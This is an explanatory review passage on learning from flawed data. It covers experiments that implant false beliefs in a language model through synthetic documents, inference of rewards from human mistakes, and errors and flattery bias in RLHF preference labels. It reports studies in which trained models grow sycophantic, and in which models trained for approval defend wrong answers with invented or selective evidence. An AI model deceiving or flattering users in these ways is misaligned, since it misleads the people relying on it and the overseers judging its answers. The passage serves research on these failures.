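The basic version of the adapter produced fewer and weaker unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting. It also strongly suppressed unwanted traits across nine settings, but lost more of the wanted ones. Two more flexible versions preserved more of the wanted traits but had more unexpected triggers. The differences between methods are uncertain because results varied widely between settings.

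### Documents openly marked as false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used Llama 3.3 70B to test explicit warnings as labels. Their usual method was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all supported one false claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane) to obviously false (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

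The researchers counted a model as believing a claim if its answers on several kinds of test were consistent with the claim. Training without warnings often produced beliefs that affected related tasks and persisted through four rounds of argument with another model. Beliefs in obviously false claims were the least robust.

Slocum and colleagues then began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In a longer version, they also pointed out which parts were false. Both warnings weakened belief in the obviously false claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. The model could understand the warnings, since it easily recognized the documents as false when asked about them directly. Making the warning more conspicuous didn't help either.

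The result changed when the researchers trained the model to pretend. They switched from documents to conversations, each with an instruction that listed the false facts, called them false, and told the model to act as if they were true. When they removed this instruction after training, the model no longer believed any of the claims. Simple warnings in conversations again affected only the obviously false claims, so the conversational format alone doesn't explain the change. Training on documents with an instruction to pretend reduced belief in the claims but didn't fully prevent it.

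Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction leads the model to play a role, and that training changes how it answers in that role but not how it answers outside it. The instruction also contained the false facts, so the answers may have been unsurprising given the instruction. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the longer warning on the documents also summarized the facts and still failed.

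### What makes a label work

The labels that stop a model from copying a behavior make that behavior more predictable. An instruction to speak Spanish makes Spanish answers likely, and an instruction to pretend makes false answers likely. A warning that a document is false does much less to make its claims predictable, because it isn't an instruction to repeat them. If the document claims that Roman concrete absorbs methane, learning that claim still helps the model predict the rest of the text.

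The model also needs comparable examples without the bad label. A robot's training data include many actions labeled positive and many labeled negative, often in similar situations. But the false documents all supported the same claim and all carried the warning. The ordinary web pages in the mixture would rarely have discussed Roman concrete, so the model wasn't shown that unmarked documents contradict the false claim. For gravity, pretraining had already supplied many unmarked documents with the correct law. This could explain why the warnings helped most with obviously false claims, although Slocum and colleagues did not test this explanation.

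A label may control what a model says without controlling what it believes. In their standard method, Slocum and colleagues put a short tag before every false document and did not train the model to produce the tag. The model then brought up the false claim less often in unrelated conversations but still treated it as true when asked, which suggests that habits are easier to tie to a label than facts are.

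Leaving a bad example unlabeled does more harm than labeling a good one as bad. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced some of their clean answers with flawed ones, the unwanted trait leaked much more. When they instead put clean answers among the inoculated examples, leaks hardly changed. A developer using this method who is unsure about an example should treat it as bad, even if few clean examples remain. In the paper's tests, a clean set of only 1 percent still reduced leaks when the model trained on it enough times.

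## Can human mistakes reveal human values?

A quality label or an inoculation instruction helps only if somebody can recognize the fault. When people demonstrate a task or judge answers, nobody labels most of their mistakes. Some questions, such as how much risk is worth taking to save time, have no reference answer. Some researchers argue that people's mistakes can help show what they want, because the way they err depends on what they care about. Others have proved that behavior alone is not enough to identify which actions were mistakes.

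### Choosing better options more often

Most work on human error starts from the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options exponentially more often:

P(a) = exp(β Q(a)) / Σ exp(β Q(b)), summed over all options *b*.

Q(a) is what option *a* is worth to the person, including its later consequences, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always choosing the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula from preference learning.

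A learner can run the model backward. For two options, the formula becomes

log [P(a)/P(b)] = β [Q(a) − Q(b)].

Suppose a person picks an apple over a pear 73 percent of the time and an apple over a lemon 95 percent of the time. The logarithms of the odds are about 1 and 3, so the difference in reward between the apple and the lemon is about three times the difference between the apple and the pear, whatever β is. If the person always took the apple, their choices would show only that they like it best. For longer tasks, the learner calculates how probable the observed actions would be under each of many possible rewards, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each reward.

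*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proves that this advantage of imperfect choices can be arbitrarily large. In its example, one action is worth θ, a positive whole number, and the other is worth nothing. A perfect chooser always takes the first action, which reveals nothing about θ. A Boltzmann chooser with β at 1 takes the wrong action 27 percent of the time if θ is 1, 12 percent if it is 2, and 5 percent if it is 3, so the error rate identifies θ exactly.

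The proof assumes that the learner knows β and the exact error rate. In practice, large values of θ would be hard to tell apart, because a chooser with θ = 10 errs about once in 22,000 choices and one with θ = 11 about once in 60,000. If β is unknown, a careful person with little at stake looks the same as a careless person with more at stake.

### The short-sighted driver

Chan and colleagues' main example is a simulated driver who wants to move into the right lane, where two slower cars are traveling, without losing speed. The driver plans a few steps ahead, takes the first step and plans again. The researchers varied how much the driver valued speed, using four levels.

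A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars regardless of how much they cared about speed. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake the car in front if they cared enough about speed. This is worse driving, but it reveals more about the driver's preference.

| Steps planned ahead | Information about the speed preference, out of 2 bits | Similarity of the inferred reward to the true one | Score of a car that follows the inferred reward |
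|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.940 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.350 | 0.86 |

A learner would get one bit if two of the four preferences led to overtaking, and 0.81 bits if only one did. The last two columns come from a faster method, for which 1 is a perfect result. That method started its search from the true reward, so its results should be worse in practice. The car that learned from the seven-step driver still scored 0.86 with a badly wrong reward because the test used the same merging task, and a wrong reward matters more when the situation changes.

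The team also simulated eight biases in 20 small random worlds. With 30 recorded steps, seven of the eight gave the learner more information than perfect rationality did, at one or more strengths. The exception was prospect bias, which compresses large gains and losses and gives losses a different weight. Results were similar in a small grid with holes and rewards. In that grid, a rational walker always went around a hole to the larger of two rewards. A walker who planned only five steps ahead went for the smaller reward if it was worth anything, so the learner could tell from the walker's path whether it was.

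These results are best cases, since the researchers compared each bias at its most informative strength. At many other strengths, especially extreme ones, the bias made the reward harder to infer.

### When the learner has the wrong model

In all of these tests, the learner had a correct model of the simulated person's bias. When it instead modeled the person as a Boltzmann chooser, its conclusions were often worse than its initial guess before observing the behavior.

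For example, suppose a nearby prize is worth 1, and a distant one is worth either 1 or 4 with equal odds. A short-sighted person never notices the distant prize and always takes the near one, so these choices contain no information about the distant prize's value. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model with β at 1 assigns a 50 percent chance to the person taking the near prize if the distant one is worth 1, but only 5 percent if it is worth 4. After three such choices, the learner calculates odds of more than 1,000 to 1 that the distant prize is worth 1, even if it is actually worth 4.

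In Chan and colleagues' simulations of particular biases in small worlds, a roughly correct model of the bias often helped. Learners that knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did better than those that assumed a Boltzmann chooser, and so did learners that confused two forms of short-sightedness. Theoretical results, which cover the worst case, are less encouraging. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate that a wrong model of behavior almost always leads to a wrong reward. It also cites a result by Hong and colleagues that, in tasks with continuous actions, a tiny error in the model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

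### Why behavior can't separate values from errors

A learner might hope to work out the person's values and errors together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone can't do this. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns the reward into behavior:

behavior = planner(reward).

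Suppose a man eats cake late every evening and regrets it every morning. Most people would think that he likes cake, cares more about his health, and gives in to temptation. At least three other explanations also fit his behavior perfectly. He might be maximizing a reward that is 1 for whatever he does and 0 for everything else. He might be minimizing the negative of that reward, and so doing as badly as possible by his own standards. Or he might be acting without any values at all.

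More observations don't help, because the proof already assumes complete information about what he would do in every situation. His regrets don't help either, because expressing regret is also behavior. In the left-or-right case, the learner that gave equal weight to a skilled and a contrary demonstrator had the same problem.

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Suppose that the shortest description of everything the man would do takes 1,000 bits, and that each simple operation, such as "choose the highest score" or "reverse the sign", takes 2 bits. These numbers and the lengths for his ordinary values are invented.

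| Explanation | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| He just acts | 1,002 |
| He maximizes a reward for whatever he does | 1,004 |
| He minimizes the negative of that reward | 1,008 |
| He likes cake, values health more and gives in to temptation | 1,200 |
| He has the opposite values and the opposite way of acting on them | 1,204 |

A common rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length. By that rule, "he just acts" is about 4 × 10⁵⁹ times as likely as the sensible explanation. The sensible explanation is 16 times as likely as its opposite, but no observation could change that ratio, which depends on the programming language.

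If the shortest description of a man's behavior is 1,000 bits long, no explanation of that behavior can be much shorter, because running the explanation reproduces the behavior and so describes it. The shortest description might happen to derive the behavior from his real values and weaknesses. In that case the sensible explanation would be only about as short as the others, because they could all use the same description.

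Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer, because it also has to state how far each action falls short of what the person wants. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. An explanation has to include how much of each price is a mistake, which is not clear from the prices alone. People from different cultures also judge the same behavior differently, and one person's judgments can change with the order of the questions. The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann do prove that the strange explanations are among the simplest and that reversing all the signs adds little length, given a programming language that can express the basic operations briefly.

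*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the paper, compares the problem to two theories of gravity that make identical predictions. A physicist can use either theory, but the choice matters with values because an assistant acting on the man's supposed values would bring him cake if it accepted one explanation and hide the cake if it accepted another.

The result is consistent with the short-sighted driver example, where the learner knew the driver's bias in advance. Chan and colleagues explain that they used simulated people because with real ones they would have to infer the true rewards, and they couldn't tell from the experiment if their assumptions about people's biases were wrong.

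### Assumptions that make the problem solvable

People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that do not come from observation or a preference for simplicity. One might be that someone who regrets a decision after thinking it over is probably right that it was a mistake. Every practical method for inferring values from behavior adds assumptions of this kind.

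Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, assume that what people meant to do is close to what they did, and that they were all trying to teach the same task. Their robot shifts the recorded actions, each by up to a set distance, to make the demonstrations fit a simple, consistent policy. In tests with 20 human teachers, including tests on air hockey, it generally learned better than robots that copied the recorded actions or ignored some of them. Preferring a simple policy helps because the robot considers only actions near the demonstrated ones. The developer has to choose that limit and should set it higher for novices. If all the teachers miss the puck on the same side, the simplest policy will probably miss it there too.

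Another approach is to measure people's errors on tasks with known goals. Schwarzer and colleagues trained a network on many tasks, giving it both the flawed behavior and the true reward for each one, so that it learned to infer rewards directly from behavior. In one test, a simulated robot arm only reached toward the place where an object should go and never picked anything up. The network inferred rewards from these gestures that let a new robot bring the object 82 percent of the way to its goal, compared with 90 percent for the true reward. Ordinary imitation methods made no progress.

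The network also handled demonstrations that consistently circled the wrong spot. As with the reliably wrong demonstrator, a consistent error loses no information once the learner knows what the error is. But learning the error took a lot of data. On the object-moving task, the score was 0.78 after 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 labeled situations each, and 0.02 after 80 tasks with 100 each.

Programs produced all of the flawed behavior in these tests. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their method does as well as the behavior allows if the errors follow the same pattern in training and in use. Applying this result to human values means assuming that people err about what they value in the same way as on tasks where someone else set the goal.

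### Learning from several imperfect people

Several demonstrators can provide information that one can't. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) extends the Boltzmann model by giving each demonstrator *i* a bias εᵢ and a reliability βᵢ. Demonstrator *i* acts according to the reward θ + εᵢ, where θ is the true reward they all pursue. The method estimates all of these parameters together and gives more weight to reliable demonstrators.

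The method can't detect a bias that everyone shares, because behavior depends only on θ + εᵢ, the sum of the true weight and each person's bias. Suppose speed has a true weight of 3, but three drivers act as if it were 4, 5 and 6. A true weight of 3 with biases of 1, 2 and 3 fits their driving as well as a true weight of 5 with biases of −1, 0 and 1. A learner that prefers small biases will choose 5. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore prove that the true reward is among those that fit best, but not that it is the only one.

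Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without a probability model of errors. They assume that each demonstrator comes within a known distance ε of the best possible result, and keep every reward *r* that satisfies

best possible total under r − demonstrator's total under r ≤ ε.

Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. None of the demonstrators has to be nearly optimal if together they cover enough of the task.

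The researchers tested this in a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They measured how far the best possible behavior fell short under the inferred reward, with zero as the ideal. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a standard method based on the Boltzmann model, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550. This is because that method gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do most often, and most of them walk past most of the shortcuts.

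Kim and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic tasks with five tools and five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one tool. The resulting scores ranked a perfect answer above a nearly perfect one 64 percent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 percent with all five. The standard method averaged 32 percent, worse than chance.

The limit on each person's errors is a normative assumption. It excludes the man who fails at everything he wants, because he would be as far as possible from his own best result, but it still allows a reward that is the same for every action, since any behavior is perfect under that reward. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward that best separates the demonstrators from behavior assumed to be much worse, such as acting at random. If nobody knows how large the errors are, the developer has to guess the limits and adjust them.

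Researchers can also influence people to choose more as the model assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and Knox (2025) showed people the quantities that an assumed model depends on, trained them to follow the model, or reworded the question. Each method brought people's choices closer to at least one model. The first two are hard to apply to open questions of value, where nobody can calculate the quantities or the model's answers.

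### How far raters disagree

The Boltzmann model treats human errors as random slips, most common when the options are close in value. Figures on disagreement between raters seem to fit this at first. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that the researchers who built HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human judgments from Anthropic, agreed with their raters on 63 percent of pairs. Fifty new participants agreed with the existing labels on 56.1 percent. In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data, agreement between people approached 80 percent.

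If each pair had a right answer and two raters independently missed it with probability *r*, they would agree with probability

(1 − r)² + r².

Agreement of 80 percent would then imply an error rate of about 11 percent, 63 percent would imply about 25 percent, and 56.1 percent would imply about 33 percent. All three error rates are below one half, so with enough labels, the most common answer would usually be right.

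But disagreement isn't always error. Wu cites a study in which preferences diverged for systematic reasons in more than 30 percent of examples. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists reasons for disagreement that include ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and differing values. Averaging people's judgments of such pairs gives the majority's preference rather than an underlying right answer.

Raters' own sense of how clear a case is only weakly predicts whether another rater will agree with them. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several people judge each pair of answers and state how strongly they prefer one. A rater agreed with the others only 3.65 percentage points more often when the others' preferences were strong than when they were weak.

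Individual raters are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that, for 18.6 percent of prompts, excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority view of whether content was harmful. Some majorities would flip by chance with fewer raters, but the researchers also found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions. They argue that many responses don't reflect any real preference.

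Wu's study gives some support to that idea. Participants compared two answers and chose one. On a fifth of the trials, they then saw the answer they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and were asked why they had chosen it. They failed to report the switch in 91 percent of 200 cases. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. This person praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate when it was shown as their choice.

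This result means that a rater's explanation is poor evidence that a label is correct. It doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, because the switch came after the choice. Participants could no longer see the two answers side by side, and 40 percent showed some awareness that something was wrong.

### Errors that raters share

High agreement isn't proof of accuracy either. Raters who picked the longer answer 90 percent of the time would agree with one another on 82 percent of pairs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that shared working conditions can push raters' errors in the same direction, so the usual agreement checks miss them. Language models used as judges agree with one another even more, on over 90 percent of pairs in *TaP*, but they could share biases too.

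One widely discussed bias is a preference for answers that agree with the user. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measures the bias in three datasets, using an automated grader that matched the majority of human graders about 92 percent of the time. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than, as much as, or less than the other answer.

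| Dataset | Who judged | More | Equally | Less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website for comparing models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Some of this preference is justified, because the user is often right. In HH-RLHF, the gap was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim and 3.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was smaller for valid factual claims (14.2 points) than for invalid moral or interpersonal ones (23.4 points). In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when the user made an invalid moral claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the way judgments are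 collected matters. Chatbot Arena's voters choose the answer they personally like, often to their own question, so they may be judging answers that flatter them.

Training can turn a slight preference into a strong one. When two answers differed in agreeableness, people in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable one about 59 percent of the time. If a reward model attributed this preference entirely to agreement, the Bradley–Terry formula would give agreement a reward of about 0.36. Preference training multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(reward/β), where β here is the setting that keeps the model near its starting point. With β at 0.1, a model that had agreed with the user half the time would do so 97 percent of the time.

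Real training is less extreme, because a reward also reflects other qualities and training stops early. Still, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found evidence that reward models exaggerate small biases in their data. In tests on length, flattery and similar features, the models' preferences conflicted with those of most people 39.4 percent of the time.

There is less evidence on confident falsehoods, but it is more worrying. *Reward Bias Substitution* summarizes a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained for human approval learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. People approved of the answers more often, but the share of correct ones barely changed, so the raters' error rate rose as the model became more persuasive. The same can happen with automated checkers.

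### Adding errors to preference data

Wu also tested how much damage wrong preference labels do by swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in HH-RLHF and training reward models on the result. Randomly swapping 10 percent of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy in choosing between two answers by only 0.9 points, and with 30 percent swapped, its accuracy remained above 61 percent. But the average difference between the two answers' scores shrank much faster. For the smaller model, it halved when about 16 percent of the labels were wrong, and for the larger one, when about 33 percent were.

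It mattered greatly which labels were wrong. The table shows how often the smaller model's preference between two answers reversed.

| Labels swapped | Preferences reversed |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, the clearest cases | 23% |
| 30%, the closest calls | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Swapping the labels on the closest calls did almost as much harm as randomizing all the labels. Wu suggests that close calls contribute most to what the model learns. Another possible reason is that reversing all the close calls leaves few correct examples of the fine distinctions they depend on, whereas many similar pairs with correct labels contradict reversed clear cases. Either way, people are most likely to err on close calls, so tests that swap labels uniformly at random probably underestimate the harm from human errors.

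Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and judged the chosen answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. The test therefore measured the added errors but not those already in HH-RLHF. With half of the labels swapped, the chosen answers were no better than randomly picked ones, yet the faulty model scored its choices higher as the number of answers grew. Its scores also depended more on length, although labels swapped half the time contain no information about length.

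Developers can leave out doubtful pairs. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports better results from the more robust pairs in HH-RLHF than from ambiguous ones. But if a pair is ambiguous because people want different things, leaving it out also removes evidence of that disagreement.

### Why novices shook the jar

Actions that look like noise in a demonstration may also have a purpose. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) asked 40 passersby without robot experience to steer a robot arm with a game controller, pick up a jar of toppings and pour some on ice cream. Thirty-four succeeded, by many different routes. Fourteen shook the jar slightly after gripping it to check that it was secure, and 17 poured out a little first to see whether the jar was in the right place.

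These movements suggest that the person cared about not dropping the jar or spilling the toppings, but a Boltzmann model would count them as slips because they do not bring the jar closer to the ice cream. The researchers conclude that perfect demonstrations with added random noise are a poor substitute for human ones. The researchers recognized the purpose of the shaking by watching, which is the kind of judgment that Armstrong and Mindermann attribute to shared assumptions.

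Asking participants how much of the task was complete helped to separate harmless detours from real failures. After each tenth of a replay, they rated completion and, separately, how good the performance was. Yu and colleagues found that completion ratings varied less than half as much between people as performance ratings did. All of the failed attempts ended with completion ratings below 90 out of 100, while successful ones averaged 98.8. One participant had moved the arm back to the start and begun again, and the ratings reflected the restart. A robot that copied this demonstration might learn that going back is part of the task.

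### Which artificial results apply to people

Results about how the world works carry over best, because a recording of a slipping jar is equally accurate whoever was in control.

The theory of random label errors applies to careless clicks but not to a preference, shared by most raters, for agreeable answers. Its correction formulas also fit human raters poorly, because people probably make more errors when the choice is close or an answer is flattering.

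Comparing two answers removes the faults they share, but it doesn't remove the judge's biases. If raters favor agreement, that preference affects every pair in which one answer agrees more than the other. The successful experiments with weak and weaker answers mostly avoided this problem by using model size instead of human judgment as the label, so they don't show that human comparisons of poor answers would work as well.

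D-REX, which ranks copies of a demonstrator by how random they are, could probably learn from most of the novices with the jar. But careful shaking would also be rarer in the more random copies, so the robot might learn to treat shaking the jar as a goal in itself.

The findings on bad characters apply least to ordinary human error, since people's natural mistakes did little to make GPT-4o misaligned.

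The simulated biases fall somewhere in between. Each simulated person had one bias of constant strength, while real people have several at once, which vary with the subject and how a question is asked. The simulations show that mistakes can contain information about values, but a learner can extract it from real people's mistakes only if it has a good enough model of how they err.
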